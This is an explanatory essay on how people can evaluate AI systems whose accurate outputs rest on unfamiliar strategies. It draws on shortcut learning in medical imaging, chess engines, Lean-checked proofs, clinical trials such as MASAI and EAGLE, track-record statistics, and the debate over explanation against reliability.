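# Reviewing AI outputs that are accurate for non-human reasons

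## Right answers reached by unfamiliar routes

An AI system can match or beat trained specialists at a task while working in a way that no specialist would. A program that reads chest X-rays may detect pneumonia partly from traces that a hospital's equipment leaves on the image. A chess program may abandon an attack that most strong players would press, and still win. People who must approve such a system, or act on one of its answers, lose much of the information they normally use, because professional review depends heavily on reasons. A senior doctor asks a junior one how she reached the diagnosis, and a law partner reads the argument as well as the advice.

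A system's strategy is the set of cues and steps it uses to reach an answer, and its accuracy is how often the answer is right. In an expert-style check, someone with training judges whether the system's reasons and its handling of hard cases look right by human standards. Very different strategies can produce the same accuracy, but some of them stop working when the system is used in a new setting.

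### One score, many strategies

Suppose hospital A tests two classifiers, programs that sort scans into diseased and healthy, on 200 patients, half of them ill. The shape classifier uses the outline of the lesion and gets 180 scans right. The tag classifier uses only a tag that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. It also gets 180 right, because hospital A happens to send most of its sick patients to one scanner and most of its healthy ones to another, so the tag matches the disease 90% of the time. Hospital B then buys both programs. It assigns patients to scanners without regard to their health, so the tag matches the disease only half the time, and the tag classifier gets 100 out of 200 right, the same as guessing. The shape classifier still gets 180 right because lesions look the same at both hospitals.

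The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the system will be used. The move from A to B is a distribution shift, which means that the cases the system now handles differ from those it was trained and tested on.

Testing a model on more data of the same kind may not reveal that it has learned the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. More pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network used. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's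 accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, a program that calls everybody healthy is right 90% of the time but misses every ill patient. Testers therefore usually report two figures: sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the system labels ill, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy. This program has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

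Many systems produce a score and leave somebody to choose the operating point, the score above which the output counts as positive. For example, if two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1, an operating point of 0.5 catches one ill patient and wrongly flags one healthy one, so sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both ill patients but keeps the false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but still misses an ill patient. Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to judge the scores without choosing an operating point. It is the chance that the system scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The four patients make four such pairs, and the system ranks three of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

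AUC, like accuracy, can make a system look better than it is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital's name gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network could easily apply such a rule, because a separate network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time on images from these two.

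The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same one. In a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both sites, and the network then did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the two training hospitals. When they made pneumonia far more common at one site than at the other, the score rose for the training hospitals but not for Indiana. The Indiana score of 0.815 is imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but it is still well above chance. The network had probably learned to recognise some signs of pneumonia as well as which hospital an image came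 from.

That work is eight years old, but newer networks have the same problem. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology foundation models, large networks that learn general features from tissue images and are then used for many different tasks. Several of them grouped images more strongly by medical centre than by biology. The review is rightly cautious about what this implies, because a network may register which hospital an image came from without using that information to reach a diagnosis.

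### Shortcuts, unnoticed cues and new combinations

An accurate system that baffles an expert may be using a valid cue that experts have not noticed, rather than a shortcut. The cue could be a faint texture around a tumour that tracks how fast the tumour grows, in every hospital and on every scanner. Medical images do contain information that people are not trained to see. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Gichoya and colleagues, who showed that classifiers can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Race is not a sign of disease, however, and a diagnostic system that relied on it would be a worry.

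The cues may also all be familiar, with only their combination new. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, is the clearest example. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which most players would capture with the rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead pulled its queen back to regroup on the other side, the only plan that kept its advantage. Chess players know every element of that plan. The paper suggests that people approach a position with fixed ideas about which principles apply, and that AlphaZero does not.

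Before deployment, these possibilities can look identical because each can produce a high score, do well on fresh cases from the same source, and puzzle a specialist. When conditions change, the shortcut fails, while the others may keep working. How odd a cue looks is a poor guide to how reliable it is. The scanner tag would work at hospital A for as long as the hospital kept both scanners and sent patients to them in the same way. A cue can also look sensible and still be a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognised cows largely by the grass around them.

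### What expert-style checks take for granted

Reviewing AI outputs as if they came from a human expert relies on two assumptions. The first is that errors cluster on the cases people find hard, so a reviewer can check the difficult scans and trust the easy ones. The second is that good reasons predict good answers in other cases and settings. For example, a doctor who explains ten diagnoses well will probably get the eleventh right, even in another town.

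Both assumptions hold reasonably well among human colleagues. Two radiologists have similar eyes and training, so one tends to make mistakes on cases the other finds difficult. They also share knowledge that no X-ray contains, such as that a printed tag is not a sign of disease. The reasons they give are shared ones that generations of doctors have tried out on different patients in different places.

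Living things also reach right answers by shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by smell. Similarly, students who learn a chapter by rote can do better on a multiple-choice exam than students who understand it, and an examiner who sees only the marks will then rank them the wrong way round.

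A network that learns only from labelled images has none of the radiologists' shared background. It had no way to tell from the pictures of stars and moons that shape was what mattered. Such a network can therefore fail on cases that people find trivial. Image classifiers of the 2010s missed cows on beaches, and mistook a cat for an elephant when researchers gave the cat an elephant's skin texture. A hip-fracture detector outscored radiologists, but auditors found it unreliable on some badly displaced breaks, which people spot at once. It is unclear how far these examples apply to language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing and presumably pick up much of the background that the older networks lacked.

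### Play beyond human level

Expert-style checks can also reject a good answer because it looks strange. The longest record of this comes from chess and Go, since chess programs have played above human level since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A chess program, or engine, combines an evaluation with a search. The evaluation is a number for how good a position is for one side. The search tries out moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, evaluates the position at the end of each line, and works backwards assuming that both players choose well. Suppose one move leads to a position evaluated at +2, but the opponent's best reply brings it down to −3, while a quieter move leads to a position that looks level and is worth +0.5 after the best reply. An engine using only the evaluation would pick the first move, but with search it picks the quieter one. In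 early engines, people wrote the evaluation, and the superhuman strength came from searching far more lines than a person can. AlphaZero learned its evaluation from games against itself and combined it with search.

Some sources of superhuman skill are easier for a reviewer to follow than others. Schut and colleagues distinguish sheer computation, new reasoning over known facts, and knowledge that people do not have. If an odd chess move rests on computation, a strong player can usually step through the line and see its purpose. If it rests on a learned evaluation, the line may end in a position that the engine rates highly and the player does not, so the player still does not understand the move.

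The most famous odd move is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. A panel of professionals judging the program's moves by ordinary standards could well have counted it as an error.

As Schut and colleagues point out, the truth is much easier to establish in chess than in science or medicine, and ratings measure strength directly. An engine's owner can test a surprising idea over thousands of games, whereas a surprising diagnosis concerns one patient. Even in chess, a system that plays well on average can still have weaknesses. Schut and colleagues cite a 2022 study suggesting that AlphaZero is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are alterations designed to make a system go wrong.

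### Diagnosis in 2026

Some medical AI systems now outscore the people who would check them. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that runs on language models. *SDBench*, the benchmark's project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the procedure. The system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case file and makes up a realistic result if the file has none. A "judge" program then grades the system's final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

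Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. The gap was narrower on more typical emergency cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, and the cases were simulated, so the results don't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard had already reported in April that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency-room cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

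None of this proves that MAI-DxO reasons strangely. On the surface, it works much as a doctor does. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes a simulated panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask and which tests to order. But the reviewer has little evidence of how the underlying language model gets from the findings to the diagnosis.

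The scores alone put the reviewer in a weak position. If the 83% and the 36% came from the same cases, the physician could be right where the system was wrong in at most 17% of them. Even at that extreme, the system would be right where the physician was wrong in 64%. So when exactly one of the two is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time. On cases like these, a doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would mostly discard correct diagnoses, while one who never overruled it would accept all its errors, 17 in every hundred cases.

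### Is unfamiliar reasoning more fragile?

A system's errors are easier to manage when they cluster in a failure mode, a recognisable kind of case that the system gets wrong much more often than its average suggests. Reviewers can look for such cases and plan around them, whereas they can do little about scattered errors except know the rate. It is an open question whether accurate systems with unfamiliar strategies have failure modes that expert-style checks miss, and whether they have more of them than human experts do.

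Researchers disagree about how much the strategy matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose group found reasoning models using surface shortcuts on visual puzzles, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. She also cited AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, as a black box that seems to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that discussing what the models can do is more productive than explaining away their successes.

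Unfamiliar reasoning may well be no more fragile than human reasoning. A strategy is fragile if the cues it relies on fail in new places, and a reviewer's unfamiliarity with it doesn't guarantee that they will. Doctors' habits also come from particular hospitals and patients. A fair comparison would test the system and the experts on the same changed cases, which happens less often than it should. Zech and colleagues tested their network on cases from Indiana, but did not test Mount Sinai radiologists on the same cases.

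## When a result can be trusted without its reasons

Some answers are easy to confirm however a system reached them. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying. So before trying to understand an unfamiliar strategy, a reviewer should ask what could confirm the output without knowing the reasons. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and in medicine a controlled trial often can. Elsewhere the reviewer may have only a record of past cases, and for some decisions, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial, may lack even that.

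### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013 for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, where each step must apply a fixed rule of logic to axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill later, so a reviewer has to confirm that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms of its own.

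Lean is stricter than a human referee. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A well-known proof about randomised algorithms needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be below 1, where n is the length of the input. With k = 3, this fails for every n from 2 to 9. Experts ignore these short inputs because they are easy to handle separately, but Lean won't accept a proof that leaves them out.

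Such details used to make formal proofs very slow to write, and big projects needed teams of volunteers, but AI has changed that. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that its agents needed about 88 hours to find the answer and that the Lean version took another 17.

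A reader can know that a theorem is true without following its Lean proof. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to compute. The next day, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far. As of November 25, no human mathematician had checked the argument, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026).

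People must still check that the formal statement is the one they meant. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so an author who forgets this may prove a true theorem about the wrong quantity. Checking requires reading the statement and every definition it depends on, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

VP ≠ VNP shows what that reading involves. It concerns the permanent, a formula that differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The theorem is that no method using only additions and multiplications can find the permanent of an n-by-n matrix in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

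A reviewer who can't follow the proof can still check three details of the statement. First, the formal definition must let a method reuse its intermediate results, because otherwise the theorem covers only a weaker kind of method. Second, the number of steps must grow faster than every polynomial. Anthropic's bound is 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), while a polynomial nᶜ is 2 raised to c × log n, and the first exponent eventually exceeds the second for any c. Third, the theorem must exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

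Correct results under the same headline can differ in strength. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's own proof of VP ≠ VNP, released later the same day, has a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 instead of 4/3. The difference is larger for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's theorem lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, which the official wording of the prize problem allows. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force.

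Checking a Lean proof also does not check the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem passed the check although the original argument was wrong.

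Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere, because Lean has checked only the weaker version. The researchers also prove that no program can reliably translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving the ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. This general limit needn't stop an expert from comparing one theorem with its formal version.

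Many mathematicians object that the main point of their work has always been understanding, rather than truth alone. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. The signatories worry that companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the methods or credited earlier work.

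In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that standards of understanding have always changed. He pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. Neither side disputes that the proof checker Lean can establish that a theorem is true. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true can rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to extend the theorem still needs the reasons.

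### Trials that test the outcome

A randomised controlled trial can show that a diagnostic system helps patients even if no one knows how it works. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause.

The largest such test in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The radiologists also used the program to help spot cancers.

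The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the screening itself found nothing. This is a good test of an opaque system, because a missed cancer tends to show up later whatever the system's reasons were. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results, and the detection rates come from the review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

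| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the researchers' limit because 1.18 is below 1.20, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the range includes 1.

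The higher sensitivity should be interpreted carefully too. With AI, screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, counting the interval cancers as missed. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that screening found, because interval cancers fell by only 0.21. If detection had stayed at 5.0, that fall would have raised sensitivity only to about 76%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into nearby tissue and are the kind usually suspected of being overdiagnosed.

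A trial like this tests one version of the software, one reading rule and one group of radiologists together. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. On Norwegian screening data, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. That improvement also changes which examinations a second radiologist reads. New sites can matter as much as new software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services, but that when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, they met a distribution shift and needed to reset the operating point.

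EAGLE, an American trial, tested an AI on a task that doctors can barely do. The AI reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and looks for a low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram measures this directly, but is too expensive to give to everyone. ECGs contain information that doctors miss. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* describes a different model that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85, even among 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors had judged normal.

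Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomly assigned 120 primary-care teams either to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. The teams saw 22,641 adults with no known heart failure. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other. Doctors in the AI group ordered echocardiograms for slightly more of their patients overall (19.2% against 18.2%), and the difference was larger among the 6% of patients whom the AI flagged (49.6% against 38.1%).

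The AI's reasons mattered little in the EAGLE trial because a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, not immediate treatment, as *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes. In the AI group, 19.5% of flagged patients got a new diagnosis and about half had the scan, so roughly four in ten scans confirmed the AI's result if every diagnosis came from a scan. The consequence of a false alarm was an ultrasound. Some false alarms may have been early warnings, since in earlier work on such an AI, flagged patients with a normal echocardiogram had four times the usual risk of developing low ejection fraction later.

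EAGLE could not show how many weak hearts the AI missed, because a negative result didn't prompt a scan. It also wasn't designed to show whether patients lived longer or felt better, as *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled EAGLE with later trials from Taiwan and Nigeria and found 36% more diagnoses with AI, or one extra for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this evidence as high in its text but low in its table. The low rating seems better founded, since the clinicians knew which patients had AI results and the Nigerian trial also used a digital stethoscope.

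### Counting clean cases

Often there is no trial, only a list of cases that the system has handled without a known mistake. To see how much such a record proves, suppose the system errs on a share p of cases and its errors are independent. The chance of getting one case right is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

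(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent cases with no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n cases in a row would be error-free less than 5% of the time.

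Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error. A thousand cases are too few, because a system that errs once in 1,000 cases still has a 37% chance of getting through them without a mistake. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the reviewer needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

The rule holds only for the population that supplied the cases. Suppose the system has read 3,000 scans without an error, and 30 of them came from a portable scanner. The upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 1,000 for scans as a whole, but about 1 in 10 for portable scans. At a hospital where half the scans are portable, its error rate could be nearly 5% and still be consistent with the record. An average can hide failures in small groups of patients in the same way. Ten scans of one patient also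 provide less evidence than scans of ten patients, because they are not independent.

A track record is also worthless if nobody would have noticed the errors. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that was already in use when an outside evaluation found an AUC of only 0.63, not far above guessing. Routine use had not revealed how poorly the model worked. *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence* (Yagi, Goto and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ECG model for detecting weak hearts also did unexpectedly worse on outside data. The reviewer should therefore ask how each case in a track record was judged correct, as well as how many cases there are.

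### When the outcome comes too late

For some decisions, part of the outcome record is permanently missing. Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and detains 30. It later learns which of the 70 failed to appear or committed a new offence, but never what the 30 would have done. If a program recommends releasing 10 of those 30, its error rate on those 10 could be anything from 0% to 100%. More court records don't help, because they also lack outcomes for detained defendants.

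Researchers can estimate some of what detained defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used differences in leniency between judges. If cases are assigned to judges at random, the defendants whom only lenient judges release give some idea of what similar people detained by strict judges would have done. The method doesn't work for defendants whom every judge would detain.

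Reviewers will have to wait thirty years to score a forecast for 2056. A good record on one-year forecasts comes from a different population of questions, and a trend that holds for a year may well break within thirty. A hundred forecasts for 2056 also wouldn't be a hundred independent cases, since one war or invention could spoil most of them together. A reviewer can still test whether the forecasts contradict one another, but consistent forecasts may all be wrong.

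An AI's success at mathematics is weak evidence about how well it handles bail decisions or thirty-year forecasts. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models may not need to learn a general method to improve at code and proofs. Those fields have a clear signal of success to train on and results that software can check, which bail decisions and thirty-year forecasts lack.

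### The dispute over reliability and explanation

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether evidence of reliability is enough to trust a result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that it often is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can mean preferring a plausible story to a tested result. London still wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific task on which its accuracy has been tested.

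Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and they list four kinds of evidence for reliability: formal verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They argue that explanations can't replace this evidence, because if a second, simpler program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program too. They distinguish believing an output from acting on it, because acting also depends on the patient's values.

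In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that explanations added to an opaque model are untrustworthy, but argues for using models that people can read in full. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, and that one that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. A defendant's lawyer can check the three or four facts behind such rules in a minute, but could easily miss a typing error among 130 factors.

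The best argument for Rudin's side may be a case that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had given asthma patients intensive care and more of them survived. But a hospital that sent them home because of this rule could have killed some. Researchers caught the problem in advance by reading the model. More testing on old records would have confirmed the rule, and a trial would have exposed the problem only by putting patients in danger.

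London would reply that nobody had tested the model for the decision it was meant to guide. It predicted who would die under normal care, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. That is a fair point, but someone has to notice the difference, and a readable model makes that easier.

The case for relying on reliability alone is strongest for systems like EAGLE's, because nobody has a short list of rules for detecting a weak heart from an ECG. The two sides are closer here than they sound. Rudin's proposed rule would bar an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable one performs equally well, so the practical question is how hard the developers looked for a readable one.

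Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue for validation in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A common explanation is a heat map highlighting the part of an X-ray that most influenced the output. It doesn't show what in that region mattered, so the doctor fills in a sensible reason and may trust the system more than its accuracy warrants. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend rigorous testing, including at hospitals that supplied no training data, and see explanations as more useful to developers looking for faults than to a doctor deciding about one patient.

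All the arguments from reliability face what philosophers call the generality problem. An algorithm might be right for 95% of all patients but only 70% of pregnant ones, and it's unclear which figure justifies believing its result for a pregnant patient. The narrower group is more relevant, but narrowing it further soon leaves too few cases for the rule of three to be useful. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) widens the evidence to include how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm. That helps when cases are few, but a reviewer still doesn't know which group to count.

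In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now several generations old, but the trial shows that doctors who use an accurate system don't necessarily match its accuracy. Other studies in the review found that doctors did much worse when the AI was wrong, and that even doctors with training in AI were misled. Evidence that a model is reliable therefore doesn't establish that decisions made with it are. MASAI avoids this problem because it measured the radiologists and the software together.

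London's argument depends on being able to test the results, so it is weakest for decisions such as bail, where they can be only partly tested. Rudin's short rules are an advantage there, because a judge can check the facts that go into them and a defendant can dispute them. But the rules are derived from the same incomplete court records as an opaque model, and reading them won't reveal what the detained defendants would have done if released.

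## Measuring how far a system's strategy departs from an expert's

Few accurate systems come with a short list of rules that a judge or a doctor can read, but a reviewer can still learn something about a system's strategy from its behaviour. The reviewer can check whether the system and an expert make mistakes on the same cases, or remove some information from the cases and see whose answers change.

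### Error overlap

Two readers who use the same strategy should find the same cases hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. Two readers agree on a case, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate readers agree on most cases by luck, so the measure allows for the agreement that independent readers would reach. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, that is

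expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the readers' errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 means the readers err on exactly the same cases. A negative value means they share fewer errors than they would by chance.

Suppose two radiologists each sort the same 1,000 scans into diseased and healthy, and each get 900 right. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share 10 errors, each makes 90 errors alone, so they agree on the other 820 scans and kappa is 0. If they share 60 errors, each makes 40 alone, so they agree on 920 scans and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56.

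| Shared errors | Agreement | Kappa | First reader's errors that the second gets right | Wrong answers among agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 100 of 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 | 90 of 100 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 40 of 100 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 of 100 | 10% |

A low kappa is evidence that the system and the human reader use different strategies. It also makes the human more useful as a second reader, because the human correctly reads most of the cases the system gets wrong, and those errors show up as disagreements.

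Kappa is easy to misread. If two independent readers each make ten errors on only 100 scans, they will share three or more errors about 6% of the time, and three shared errors give a kappa of 0.22. Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and an expert makes 100, kappa can't exceed 0.17, even if the expert's errors include all 10 of the system's. A low kappa between an expert and a much better system is therefore weak evidence that their strategies differ. Mistakes in the answer key can raise kappa, since two readers who correctly reject a wrong label are counted as sharing an error.

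A high kappa doesn't prove that two strategies are the same. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list.

The researchers compared people with sixteen image classifiers. In one test, ten people and the networks sorted 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher kappa with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. CORnet-S had the top score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain at the time, so a network can do well on one such measure and still make errors unlike people's.

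These networks are old, and the gap may have narrowed since. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 follow-up in which networks trained on more data made errors more like people's.

### Scaphoid fractures

The scaphoid is a small wrist bone whose fractures are easy to miss on X-rays. *Musculoskeletal radiologist-level performance by using deep learning for detection of scaphoid fractures* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022) compared an algorithm with five specialist radiologists on 219 hands, 65 of them with a fracture. The algorithm's AUC was 0.88 and the radiologists' average was 0.87, so AUC alone is no reason to prefer one to the other.

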